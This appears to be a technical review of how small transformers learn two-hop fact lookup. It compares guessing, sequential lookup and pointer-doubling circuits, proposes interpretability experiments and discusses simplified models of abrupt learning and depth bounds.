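By step 2000, the model looks facts up instead of guessing, yet the votes against earlier bridges are three times as strong as at step 400. Finding such votes in another model would therefore not be enough to show that it was guessing. One would also have to check whether the question symbol attends equally to all the children, as it does when the model guesses, or only to the right end entity, as it does after the transition.

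The attention maps and the logit lens fit the proposed circuit well, but neither tests whether the model needs the step in which children collect parents. One could test this by removing the second layer's output at the children's positions at step 400. If the account is correct, the bridges would return as candidates and the model would guess among ten children. Its accuracy would fall from about 20% to 10%, and its loss would rise from about ln 5 = 1.61 to ln 10 = 2.30.

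### Two descriptions of the first layer

The February 2025 version of the paper gives two different accounts of what the first layer does during the guessing phase. According to the main text, it works the same way before and after the transition. Each child attends only to its own parent and copies it, so the position of "Carl" would already hold the note "son of Ben" while the model is still guessing. According to the appendix, however, every symbol at step 400 attends equally to all earlier ones, so the position of "Carl" would receive a blend of all the names so far. There, the focused copying appears only in the attention map for step 10,000.

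The appendix is probably the better guide because it describes attention maps from the trained model. The main text uses simplified illustrations and refers readers to the appendix for the empirical evidence.

The guess works under either account. In the second layer, a child can find the parents by position and copy their identities directly from the parents' vectors, so this step doesn't depend on the first layer. A three-layer model could make this guess with two of its layers.

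If the first layer already copies each parent to its child at step 400, one of the three parts of the lookup mechanism exists before the transition, and only the two searches that use it are missing. If the first layer's attention is still uniform at that step, all three parts have to develop between step 400 and the abrupt rise, and any explanation of why the rise is abrupt has to account for that. Attention maps from, say, every fifty steps between 400 and 800 would show when the copying begins, which a map from step 400 alone can't do if it starts later.

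### What the guess includes and what it lacks

By step 400, the model has learned to distinguish parents from children by position, copy symbols regardless of their roles in earlier prompts, and rule out every symbol that the prompt also uses as a parent. This narrows the possible answers from thirty to five.

The circuit favors any child who is never a parent, even one who isn't at the end of a two-hop chain. Suppose the prompt also contained the single fact "George is the father of Henry". Henry would be nobody's grandson in that prompt, but the circuit would still give him the same +1 as Carl and Frank. Training never corrects this because every fact in the training prompts belongs to a two-hop chain. Adding such a fact would be a simple way to test whether a model guesses by this rule or takes chain length into account.

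The same rule gives the right answer when there is only one chain. With just Adam, Ben and Carl, Adam's total is −2, Ben's is 0 and Carl's is +1, so the model picks Carl without following any link. Adding one distractor chain reduces Carl's share to a half. Llama2-7B shows this pattern on the English prompts, which is why Guo and colleagues place it at the stage just before the transition. But parents and children do not simply alternate in English sentences, so a large model would have to identify them by grammar or wording. Matching outputs do not show that it then subtracts one group from the other.

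The circuit does not use the name in the question. If the prompt asked about David instead of Adam, the table of votes would not change, and Carl and Frank would still tie. The last symbol in the prompt is the name being asked about, but the head in the third layer chooses what to attend to by position and gives every child the same weight whichever name is there.

It also would not be enough for that head to search for a name in the information collected at the children's names. The blend at "Carl" contains Adam, David and Ben, and the blend at "Frank" contains those three names and Erik. A search for "Adam" would match all four children, and a search for "Ben" would match both Carl and Frank. To choose between Carl and Frank, the model needs information at "Carl" that contains only Ben, and it must find Ben before it searches for that information.

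## How the trained model looks up the two facts in order

After the abrupt transition, the three-layer model first finds Ben, then searches for a position that holds "Ben" and no other copied name. Guo and colleagues describe a circuit with one step per layer. Their evidence is mainly attention maps from training step 10,000, which show how strongly each position attends to every other.

### The two-chain prompt in three layers

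Written only as symbols, the prompt about fathers and sons is "Adam Ben David Erik Ben Carl Erik Frank Adam", where the last "Adam" is the question symbol.

1. In the first layer, each child attends to the symbol just before it, which is its parent, and copies that symbol into its buffer space. The first Ben now also holds "Adam", and Carl also holds "Ben".
2. In the second layer, the question symbol compares its own identity, "Adam", with the contents of these buffers. The buffer at the first Ben matches, so the question symbol copies "Ben" into a buffer of its own.
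3. In the third layer, the question symbol compares the copied "Ben" with the same first-layer buffers. The buffer at Carl matches, and the question symbol copies "Carl", which the unembedding turns into the answer.

| Position | After the first layer | After the second layer | After the third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Ben | Ben, copied Adam | no change | no change |
| First Erik | Erik, copied David | no change | no change |
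| Carl | Carl, copied Ben | no change | no change |
| Frank | Frank, copied Erik | no change | no change |
| Adam (question) | Adam | Adam, copied Ben | Adam, copied Ben, copied Carl |

The table shows only the information the circuit uses. Every position has to attend to something in every layer, so the real vectors also contain information that plays no part in the lookup. The votes against earlier bridges, which are still there at step 2000, may be an example.

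According to the abstract of the paper's revised version, early layers retrieve "the preceding and the bridge concepts", and the model then uses them to infer the answer. This fits the same circuit if "preceding" means the parent that the first layer copies to each child and "bridge" means what the second layer copies to the question symbol. In the February 2025 version, which is more specific, the preceding symbols go to the children throughout the prompt, and only the bridge goes to the question symbol.

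*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) distinguishes two operations in a circuit of this type. The first layer does adjacent position matching, which works the same way whatever symbols the prompt contains. The two later layers do same-token matching, which depends entirely on those symbols.

The question comes after all the facts, so every buffer is full by the time the question symbol searches. The distance between the two facts of a chain doesn't matter, and their order shouldn't either. The circuit would find Carl even if "Ben Carl" came before "Adam Ben", an order that never occurs in training. It would have trouble if Ben had two sons, because both sons' buffers would hold "Ben" and the question symbol would divide its attention between them.

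### Why distractor chains drop out

In this circuit, each attention score compares one thing that the question symbol holds with one thing that another position holds. Guo and colleagues write the scores for position j as

second layer: score(j) = β · ⟨content(question), buffer₁(j)⟩

third layer: score(j) = γ · ⟨buffer₂(question), buffer₁(j)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, as in any query-key score. Content is a symbol's own identity, buffer₁ is what the first layer copied to a position, and buffer₂ is what the second layer copied to the question symbol. The numbers β and γ measure how strongly each head's weights amplify a match. Guo and colleagues treat the vectors of different symbols as perpendicular and of length one, so the inner product is 1 when the two symbols are the same and 0 when they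 differ.

For the question about Adam, the second-layer score is β at the first Ben and 0 at Erik, Carl and Frank. In the third layer, the score is γ at Carl and 0 at the other children. Erik and Frank score 0 in both layers because their buffers hold "David" and "Erik", and the question symbol's query matches neither name. If the question were about David, the same weights would lead to Erik and then to Frank.

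Distractors still take a small share of the attention, because softmax gives some weight even to a score of 0. A prompt with n chains has 4n + 2 positions, including the start marker and the question symbol. If the matching position scores s and all others score 0, the match receives a share of

eˢ / (eˢ + 4n + 1).

With s = 10, the share is 99.96% for two chains, 99.90% for five and 99.81% for ten. It would fall to 50% at about 5,500 chains.

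Guo and colleagues conclude that the circuit can handle any number of distractors, but they test this prediction on a fine-tuned Llama2-7B rather than on the small model. The small model has 30 symbols, enough to name at most ten chains. A prompt with ten chains would be 42 symbols long, whereas every training prompt has 22. The first layer finds parents by position, so in the longer prompt it would have to do this at positions that never occurred in training. The matching rule places almost no limit on the number of chains, but the copying it relies on might fail in longer prompts.

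Adding the single fact about George and Henry would be a smaller change, and it would distinguish lookup from guessing. The guessing circuit raises Henry's score as an answer, but the lookup circuit does not, because following the facts from Adam leads to neither George nor Henry.

### Keeping a symbol apart from its copies

The lookup works only if the model can distinguish a symbol's own identity from a copy of another symbol stored at the same position. If both used the same directions in the residual stream, a search for "Adam" would match the first Adam and the question symbol itself, in addition to the first Ben. Two thirds of the attention would then go to positions where the model would only read "Adam" again. In the third layer, a search for "Ben" would match both Bens in addition to Carl.

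To show that the model keeps the two apart, Guo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each symbol's value vectors and its embedding, the vector with which it enters the network. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random vectors with 256 entries, it typically differs from 0 by about 1/√256, or 0.06. The value vectors were less similar to the embeddings than this baseline, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence for separate buffer spaces.

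The evidence is fairly weak, because a model would probably pass this test before any training. Its random initial value weights already turn each embedding into a vector that points in an unrelated direction. Low similarity shows that training did not bring the two together, but it leaves open whether later heads read the copies separately and whether the second layer's buffer is separate from the first layer's.

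The 30 symbols need at most 30 directions for their identities and another 30 for each of the two buffers, and the 22 positions need at most 22. The total is at most 112 of the 256 available directions, so there is at least enough room.

In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that random weights already provide usable buffers. They consider vectors that are sums of several items, each multiplied by its own random matrix. A head can compare one item from one such vector with one item from another, with an error of order n/√d, where n is the number of items in each vector and d is the number of entries. For two items and 256 entries, the error is about an eighth, compared with a score of 1 for a match. Training therefore has to teach the heads which buffer to read, but it doesn't have to create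 the buffers.

The logit lens results of Guo and colleagues are also relevant to the buffers. They show that a symbol's average value vector predicts the symbol itself, so the heads do copy identities. While the model was guessing, the question symbol received only a tenth of each child's value vector, but once it attends to Carl alone, it receives all of Carl's.

The self-prediction and the low cosine similarity can both hold only if the unembedding reads symbols from different directions than those in which they enter the network. If so, the "Ben" that the question symbol copies in the second layer probably also raises the logit of "Ben", and the vote for Carl has to outweigh it. The third-layer votes against earlier bridges would help.

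### The same circuit in another model's weights

A head's weights can show what it would match in any prompt, while an attention map shows only where it attends in a given prompt. Wang and colleagues examined the weights of a similar model that they had trained on two-step questions. Their model also has three layers with one head each, and their prompts also consist of pairs of symbols followed by the symbol the question is about.

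Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly a question symbol that holds x would attend to a position whose first-layer buffer holds y, for every pair of symbols x and y. If the circuit matches identical symbols, the grid of values should be high along the diagonal, where x and y are the same, and low elsewhere. They found this pattern for both lookups. To follow it through training, they applied softmax to each row and averaged the diagonal entries. This score is 1 if every symbol matches only itself and 1/n if the head weights all n symbols equally. The score rose at the same time as the model's accuracy.

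They also found that the combined weight matrix between the two symbols in this calculation is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Such weights compare any two symbols directly, so the lookup should also work for symbols the model has never seen.

Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they built prompts from familiar symbols in pairs that never occurred in training, and the model answered all of them correctly. Then they replaced the bridge with one of 40 symbols absent from training, whose embeddings were still random, and accuracy remained above 82%. A model that had memorised associations between particular symbols could not do this, because it would have learned none for the new bridge.

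These results come from a separately trained model and are stronger evidence for the circuit than attention maps alone, but they only show what the weights can match. The main calculation also leaves out the feedforward layers (multilayer perceptrons), which Wang and colleagues add in an appendix.

### What the attention maps leave open

Attention maps are more informative in the model of Guo and colleagues than in a large language model. Each layer has only one head, and skipping all the perceptrons at step 10,000 barely changes accuracy, so the maps show nearly every route information could take to the answer. In the second layer, the question symbol attends to the bridge of its own chain. In the third, it attends to the end entity, so the answer "Carl" almost certainly reaches the output from Carl's position in the prompt.

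The maps do not show what makes the third layer select Carl. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to list the possibilities. It describes attention weights as combinations of elementary comparisons, each between something earlier heads wrote at one position and something they wrote at another. With one head per layer, a position can hold four kinds of symbol information before the third layer: its own symbol, one copied there by the first layer, one copied by the second, and one that the first layer copied to an intermediate position and the second layer copied on from there.

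That allows sixteen kinds of same-symbol comparison in the third layer. Sequential lookup matches the "Ben" that the question symbol copied in the second layer with the "Ben" that Carl's position copied in the first. Pointer doubling, the alternative that theory predicts, would instead match the question's own "Adam" with an "Adam" that had reached Carl's position through Ben. Both end with the question symbol attending to Carl. The second-layer map supports sequential lookup, because pointer doubling does not require the question symbol to attend to Ben. But the model could attend to Ben without using the result. Musat and colleagues show that their list of comparisons can be used to detect circuits automatically in trained weights, which would be a useful check here.

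Attention maps, the logit lens and cosine similarity record what happens in the model without changing it, so their evidence is correlational. The only causal test that Guo and colleagues ran on the trained network was to skip the perceptrons. It shows that the model can work without them, but not that each step of the lookup is necessary.

One simple test is to freeze the attention. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* fixed every head of a small model to its average attention pattern and found that the model still mostly worked, so its attention pattern could not explain most of what it did. In the lookup model, freezing the first layer should not reduce accuracy, because children attend to their parents in the same way in every prompt. Freezing the second layer should reduce accuracy to 20% or less, because the question would no longer determine which bridge the model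 finds. Freezing the third layer should have about the same effect.

Another test keeps only the connections in the proposed circuit and removes the rest. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers kept much of their performance under this test, after minor changes to the traced circuits. One of these was an induction circuit that ran mainly through a perceptron, so a trained model can use components that an induction head does not need.

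Activation patching could test each step of the lookup separately. In each experiment below, the question is about Adam, and the normal answer is "Carl".

| What to test | What to replace | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The notes at the end entities | The first layer's output at Carl and Frank, with outputs from a prompt in which Erik is Carl's father and Ben is Frank's | The second layer still finds Ben, but the answer becomes "Frank" |
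| The notes at the bridges | The first layer's output at the first Ben and first Erik, with outputs from a prompt in which David is Ben's father and Adam is Erik's | The second layer finds Erik, and the answer becomes "Frank" |
| The use of the bridge | The second layer's output at the question symbol, with the output from the same facts and a question about David | The answer becomes "Frank", although the question symbol is still Adam |
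| The final copy | The third-layer value vector at Carl, with one for Henry, who is not in the prompt | The answer becomes "Henry" |

The experiment on the use of the bridge is the most informative because it separates the question symbol's own identity from the symbol it has copied. The copied symbol should be replaced with "Erik" only in the third layer's query, because otherwise "Erik" would also reach the unembedding directly and could change the answer without any lookup. If the answer became "Frank", the third layer would be searching for the copied bridge. If it stayed "Carl", the model would be finding Carl in some other way, even though its attention maps look like those of a sequential lookup.

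## Mathematical models of the sudden change

The small transformer suddenly starts to answer correctly after hundreds of training steps in which its answers do not depend on the question. To explain this, Guo and colleagues built a model with only three trainable numbers, one for the strength of each of the lookup circuit's three stages. They adapted the idea from *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024), which modelled the one-hop induction head in a similar way.

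### One number for each stage

The first number, α, sets how strongly a child attends to its parent in the first layer. The second, β, sets how strongly the question symbol attends to the bridge in the second layer, and γ does the same for the end entity in the third. Guo and colleagues assume that every other attention score is zero, which allows them to replace softmax with a simpler function:

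S(u, M) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + M).

This is the share of attention that goes to a position with score u when it competes with M positions that score 0. The three shares are

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(β · w₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γ · w₁ · w₂, 2N).

In the prompt about fathers and sons, w₁ is the share of the first Ben's attention that goes to Adam, so Ben's position holds a copy of "Adam" at strength w₁. The question symbol compares its own "Adam" with this weakened copy, so the match scores β · w₁ rather than β. The question symbol then copies "Ben" at strength w₂. Carl's position holds another copy of "Ben", at strength w₁, so the last comparison is between two weakened copies and scores γ · w₁ · w₂.

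The loss depends only on w₃, the share of attention that reaches the right end entity:

loss = −ln S(ξ · w₃, V),

where V is the vocabulary size, 30, and ξ is the output scale, which converts attention to Carl into a logit for "Carl". Guo and colleagues fix ξ at 30.

N determines how many positions attention is divided among. The question symbol can attend to all 2N symbols in the facts, and ten facts contain twenty symbols, so N is 10. A child can attend only to earlier positions, of which there are few near the start of the prompt and almost 2N near the end, so N is roughly the average. Reddy makes the same simplification for item-label pairs. Guo and colleagues also use N for the full sequence length, 23, but probably not here, because 2N would then be 46 and the prompt has only 22 symbols.

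### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

The table gives the loss at a few settings, calculated from these equations with N = 10.

| α | β | γ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.048 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.079 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
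| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.048 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.049 | 2.06 |

Raising all three numbers from 0 to 2 lowers the loss by only 0.11, while raising them from 2 to 4 removes nearly all of the loss. The last three rows show that two strong stages do little without the third. With α and β at 5, for example, the model has retrieved Ben at the question symbol, but the loss is no lower than at the start because nothing yet uses Ben to look up Carl.

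Training changes each number in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that number. For γ, the size of the gradient is

ξ(1 − p) · w₃(1 − w₃) · w₁w₂,

where p is the probability of the right answer. At the start, w₁w₂ is 1/11 × 1/21, or 1/231, and the whole gradient is about 0.005. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises γ by about 0.0005. The gradients for α and β both contain γ as a factor, so they are exactly zero while γ is zero.

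As γ grows, α begins to grow, followed by β. When γ is 1 and α and β are still 0, the gradient for α is about ten times that for β, because β acts only through the copy of "Adam" at the first Ben, and the strength of that copy, w₁, is still 1/11. An increase in any of the three parameters makes the gradients for the other two larger, so growth that was almost imperceptible becomes very fast.

Guo and colleagues trained the three numbers by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then fell abruptly as all three numbers rose together. The timing depends on details missing from the paper, such as the starting values. If all three numbers start at zero, the equations predict a drop near step 2,900 for N = 10 and after step 20,000 for N = 23. Starting values somewhat above zero would make the drop happen earlier.

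The position of the drop is also not comparable with step 800 in the full transformer, so the relevant result is the shape of the curve. Guo and colleagues trained the transformer with a different optimiser, Adam, which rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. Small gradients therefore slow Adam much less than they slow plain gradient descent.

The flat stretch also starts at a lower loss than expected. Guo and colleagues describe the untrained model as close to a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which would give a loss of 3.40, but with N = 10 the formula gives 2.10. This is because the formula includes the attention that reaches Carl by accident but leaves out the equal amounts that reach every other name. In a real network, these would raise the other names' logits too, so Carl would gain no advantage.

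### What the simulation shows about guessing

Guo and colleagues use the simulation to test whether guessing causes the early decline in the transformer's loss and whether the lookup circuit causes the abrupt drop. They reason that, if so, a model with only the lookup circuit should show the abrupt drop without the early decline. It does, and they conclude that both hypotheses hold.

The simulation supports the second hypothesis fairly well. It shows that a chain of three dependent stages is enough to produce a long plateau and a sudden drop without any change in the data or the training method, but it does not show that only this circuit could do so. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports the same plateau and drop in a problem without attention, where three lists of numbers have to multiply to a given result. If one list is fixed at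 its final value, the other two are learned faster but the plateau and drop remain, whereas if two are fixed, the loss falls smoothly from the first step.

A sudden drop is therefore typical of learning several things that are useful only together, and it is weak evidence of which things were learned. Pointer doubling also has stages that depend on each other, so it could produce a similar curve. The introduction to Guo and colleagues' paper presents the three-number model as a way to study why training finds sequential lookup instead of pointer doubling. The model can't explain this, because it contains only one circuit.

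The evidence for the first hypothesis is weaker. The simulation leaves out guessing, but also almost everything else in the network, including the votes of the other children, the second-layer attention of every position except the question symbol, and all learning in the output step. Any of these could explain why the transformer's loss falls early on. The best evidence for guessing comes from the transformer itself, where the end entities at step 400 already vote for themselves and against earlier bridges.

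Singh and colleagues show how to run a more direct test. They trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters, with labels drawn from a set of five, and then one of the two characters again. This network also guessed first, with its loss settling near ln 2 and its accuracy near 50%. It tended to give both labels in the prompt equal weight rather than follow a fixed preference for one of them.

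Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while holding selected internal activations at chosen values throughout, a method they call clamping. They identified three parts that have to develop together: copying the previous token, matching the question with that copy, and passing the label to the output. When they supplied the copying and the matching, the network smoothly learned to pass on the label. When they supplied the copying and the output instead, it learned the matching with a much less pronounced plateau and drop. Unlike the simulation by Guo and colleagues, this experiment lets the unclamped parts of the real network learn.

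For two-hop prompts, one could set the second layer's output to zero at the children's positions from the first training step, so that they can't collect parents. If guessing works as Guo and colleagues describe, the early decline in loss should then stop near 2.30, with ten candidates left, rather than near 1.61. The question symbol could still collect parents for itself, so one might need to restrict its second-layer output too. In the opposite experiment, one would force the question symbol to attend evenly in the second layer throughout training. It could then guess but never find its bridge, and the loss should stay near 1.61.

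Musat and colleagues use another approach on a one-hop task. After every training step, they remove any change to the weights outside four chosen directions, three for an induction head and one for answering from memory. The network still learns in nearly the same way. This is stronger evidence than a separate set of equations, because the restricted and unrestricted networks have the same architecture, data and loss.

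### Does guessing speed up the lookup or delay it?

Learning to guess might bring a network closer to the lookup circuit, or it might teach the network things it must later unlearn. The three-number model can't settle this either. Its output scale is fixed at 30 from the beginning, so attention to Carl raises the logit of "Carl" even before training. In the transformer, this link has to develop, and the end entities' growing contributions to their own logits suggest that much of it develops while the network learns to guess. Guo and colleagues' model therefore leaves out the guess but may still include part of what the transformer learns during the guessing phase.

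Reddy's model includes this step. It has two attention strengths and a third number for how well the output step recognises the labels that attention brings to it. The task is to give the label of an item after N labelled items, when there are L possible labels in all. The loss is

ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)),

where z is the right label's lead over the other labels in the prompt and z′ is its lead over labels that do not appear there. Reddy's main experiments use eight pairs and 32 labels. At first both leads are zero and the loss is ln 32 = 3.47. A network that has learned only to favour labels in the prompt has a large z′ but a z of zero, and its loss is ln 8 = 2.08. The formula therefore covers both guessing and lookup.

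At the start, only the output step has a gradient, and its size is (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or about 0.044 for these values. This gradient comes entirely from the benefit of ruling out absent labels. As the output step improves, the loss begins to depend on the two attention strengths, which then grow quickly. In this account, learning to guess among the labels that are present helps the induction head form.

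Reddy tested this by cutting the number of labels to eight. Every prompt then contained all eight, so knowing which labels were present no longer helped. In a reduced model, only two of six runs learned to look labels up, and the other four converged to a worse solution. The full two-layer network also stopped learning the task reliably.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found the opposite effect. Their transformers read sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it, with new probabilities for every sequence. The networks first predicted symbols from how often each had occurred, which gives mediocre predictions, and only later from what had followed the current symbol. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that these counts did not help prediction, the networks skipped most of the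 plateau and learned the better method much faster. This held even when they were tested on the original kind of sequence.

The two results are compatible if an early solution helps when the later circuit can reuse its parts and hinders when it trains those parts to do something else. In Reddy's task, guessing trains the output step, which the induction head also needs. In a simplified model of the other task, Edelman and colleagues found that the first updates push the first layer towards attending to the current symbol, whereas the better method needs the previous one. Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of guessing, because changing the training data can also affect the later circuit directly.

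An early solution can also slow a later one by leaving it less to improve. Musat and colleagues prove that when a network can answer some prompts from memory, the induction head's gradient is multiplied by roughly the fraction of prompts it can't answer that way. If the network can answer nine prompts in ten from memory, about a tenth of the gradient remains. Guessing among end entities has a much smaller effect because it doesn't fully solve any prompt. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. This factor falls only from 0.97 for a guess among thirty symbols to 0.80 for a guess among five.

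Guessing in the two-hop transformer seems to share only some parts with the lookup circuit. In both, the third layer copies a child's identity to the question symbol, and the output step turns it into an answer. But a search has to replace the even attention in the third layer, and also in the first layer if the appendix of Guo and colleagues' paper describes that layer correctly. The shared output step is a reason to expect that guessing helps the model learn the lookup, but no experiment on this task has tested this.

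Reddy's method would need changes to work here. With a vocabulary of only fifteen symbols, five chains would use every symbol in every prompt, but the network could still narrow its guess to the five end entities. Clamping the children's second-layer output would be a better test. If the drop then came later than step 800, or not at all, guessing would be helping the lookup circuit to form. If the drop came earlier, guessing would be delaying the circuit.

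### Why longer prompts may take longer to learn

Guo and colleagues chose their three numbers based on what they saw in the trained transformer. For the one-hop task, Muşat and colleagues derived a similar set from the training process. They studied a simplified version of their two-layer transformer for lists of N item-label pairs. This version has 28D² weights when its vectors have D entries, or 28,672 for D = 32. They prove that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the values of D and N.

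The proof relies on a symmetry in the data: the items and labels are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them together gives an equally likely set of prompts. The average gradient must therefore stay the same under any such rotation. The only weight changes this allows are ones that treat all directions alike, and a single number can describe each of them. The first layer has three such numbers, the second has twelve and the output step has four. The result assumes that all weights start at zero and that each training step uses the gradient averaged over all possible prompts, but the weights of a network trained on random batches also had the predicted structure.

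Only three of the 19 numbers grew large. Together they form an induction head, with one number for each attention layer and one for the output step. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other sixteen at zero, the induction head appeared at about the same time or slightly earlier, so it does not need the other sixteen to form. Early guessing may still be necessary, because one of the three, the output strength, produces the early guess by itself.

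With untrained attention, the question receives an average of everything in the prompt. If the prompt has N pairs, the right label makes up 1/(2N) of that average. Passing the average to the output is slightly better than answering with zeros. For 16 pairs, it lowers Muşat and colleagues' loss, the squared error, from 1 to 0.97 at best. This advantage shrinks as prompts get longer, so the output strength takes time proportional to N to develop.

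The second layer learns next, and more slowly. It has to match the question with copies that the untrained first layer makes at a strength of only about 1/N, and the right label also contributes only about 1/N to the average. Its gradient is therefore proportional to 1/N², and the time it needs is proportional to N². Once the second layer has learned, the first layer has a strong gradient and learns soon after. For long prompts, doubling the number of pairs should make the induction head take about four times as long to appear. Muşat and colleagues confirmed this trend in simulations. The proof applies only when the three numbers alone are trained, the vectors are mutually perpendicular, and the right label is always in the last pair.

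Distractors could slow the formation of a two-hop circuit even more than that of a one-hop circuit, because the two-hop circuit has one more faint copy to work with. This is an inference from the one-hop result, but the equations of Guo and colleagues also support it. At the start, w₁ is about 1/N, and w₂ and w₃ are each about 1/(2N), so the gradient for γ is roughly proportional to 1/N³. Going from five chains to ten lowers it from 0.0052 to 0.0008. With all three numbers starting at zero, the drop would move from about step 2,900 to about step 18,000, which is roughly six times later, compared with the four times expected for one hop.

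These figures are unreliable for a real transformer because the equations leave out guessing, which may shorten the plateau, and assume plain gradient descent, whereas the transformer's optimiser partly compensates for small gradients. The content of the prompt also matters, as well as its length. For one hop, Musat and colleagues prove that when distractors greatly outnumber relevant pairs, stating the relevant pair b times makes the induction head's gradient about b times as large. Repeating the two facts of the target chain might offset some of the delay that distractors cause.

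The delay would affect only how long the circuit takes to learn, since the trained circuit loses very little attention to additional chains. An experiment could train the same three-layer network on two, five and ten chains and record when the loss drops. Each test would need both plain gradient descent and the usual optimiser, because the predicted N³ growth might appear only with plain gradient descent.

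## The alternative circuit that theory predicts, and which one training finds

Sequential lookup does all its searching at the end of the prompt, where the question symbol finds Ben and then Carl. A transformer could also join the two facts earlier, so that Carl's position already holds his grandfather's name when the question symbol searches for that name. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) designed a circuit of this kind, called pointer doubling, in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, and proved that it can follow a long chain in few layers. Guo and colleagues adapted it to two hops and called the result the double induction head mechanism, but they found a different circuit in their small transformer.

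### Joining the facts before the question

On the prompt "Adam Ben David Erik Ben Carl Erik Frank Adam", pointer doubling works as follows.

1. In the first layer, each child copies its parent, as in sequential lookup.
2. In the second layer, each end entity searches for the name it has copied. Carl's position holds a copied "Ben", so it attends to the first Ben and copies the "Adam" stored there. In the same way, Frank's position gets "David" from the first Erik.
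3. In the third layer, the question symbol compares "Adam" with these newly copied sources. Carl's position matches, and the question symbol copies "Carl".

| | Sequential lookup | Pointer doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at Carl after layer 2 | Ben | Ben, Adam |
| Copies at Frank after layer 2 | Erik | Erik, David |
| Copies at the question symbol after layer 2 | Ben | none |
| Search in layer 3 | "Ben" among the copied parents | "Adam" among the copied grandfathers |

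The second layer of pointer doubling performs the same computation whatever the question is. Changing the question from Adam to David changes only the search in the third layer, whereas in sequential lookup it changes both searches.

The three-number model of training gives no reason to expect one circuit over the other, because its equations also describe pointer doubling if the number of competing positions in the second stage is changed from 2N to the number of positions before Carl. The scores keep the same form. The copied "Ben" at Carl has strength w₁, so the search for the first Ben scores β · w₁. Carl's position then receives an "Adam" of strength w₁ · w₂, and the question symbol compares its own full-strength "Adam" with it, for a score of γ · w₁ · w₂.

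The equations omit one difference between doubling and sequential lookup. In doubling, a search for "Ben" matches two positions before Carl, one where Ben is Adam's son and one where he is Carl's father. Half of the attention would go to a position that holds no "Adam", unless the head also uses position to tell children from parents. Sequential lookup avoids this problem because it searches the copied parents, and only one position holds a copied "Ben". This difference could make doubling a little harder to learn, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

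### How depth grows with the number of hops

Sanford and colleagues study a task called k-hop induction. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last symbol is "a". The first hop finds the most recent earlier "a" and moves to the symbol after it, "b". The second hop finds the most recent "b" before that one and moves to the symbol after it, "c", which is the two-hop answer. Each hop leads further back in the text.

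In this construction, the first two layers form an induction head that links each position to the one a single hop away. In each later layer, every position attends to the position it is linked to and copies that position's link. The links therefore span two hops after the third layer, four after the fourth and eight after the fifth. Following k hops takes ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with one head per layer and vectors whose size does not depend on the length of the prompt. Sequential lookup makes one hop per layer, so it takes k + 1 layers.

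| Hops | Layers for pointer doubling | Layers for sequential lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 | 6 | 17 |

Sequential lookup and doubling both need three layers for two hops, and the transformer of Guo and colleagues has three. Doubling therefore saves no layers on their task, though they present it as notable that training found sequential lookup when doubling is optimal in depth. Four hops in a four-layer model would be a better test, since only doubling fits in four layers.

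The proof that depth must grow with log k rests on a conjecture about distributed computing, where many machines each store a small part of a large input and exchange messages in rounds. The input describes points joined either in one large ring or in two rings of half the size. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, telling these cases apart takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. They also show how to write the ring problem as a k-hop prompt, in which enough hops lead back to the starting point only if there are two small rings. A transformer of moderate width that solved long chains in far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture, which Liu and colleagues describe as widely believed.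 The result applies to chains whose length grows with the prompt, so it sets no exact minimum for two hops or for eight.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, avoids the conjecture by simplifying the network. He assumes that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares information, and then copies everything stored there. The stretch of a chain stored at one position can at most triple with each layer, so D hops need at least log₃(2D) layers, which rounds up to two layers for two or four hops and three for eight. This bound is looser than the construction suggests, partly because it ignores causal masking.

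Masking can rule out early joining. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, consider chains in which every hop after the first also depends on part of the question, as if each man in the prompt had many sons and the question specified which son to follow in each generation. The facts come before the question, so masking prevents the positions that hold them from using the question to join the right facts in advance. Chen and colleagues prove, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that L layers are not enough for L such steps unless the model's size grows as a power of the prompt length n, while L + 1 layers are enough for a small model. Without masking, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

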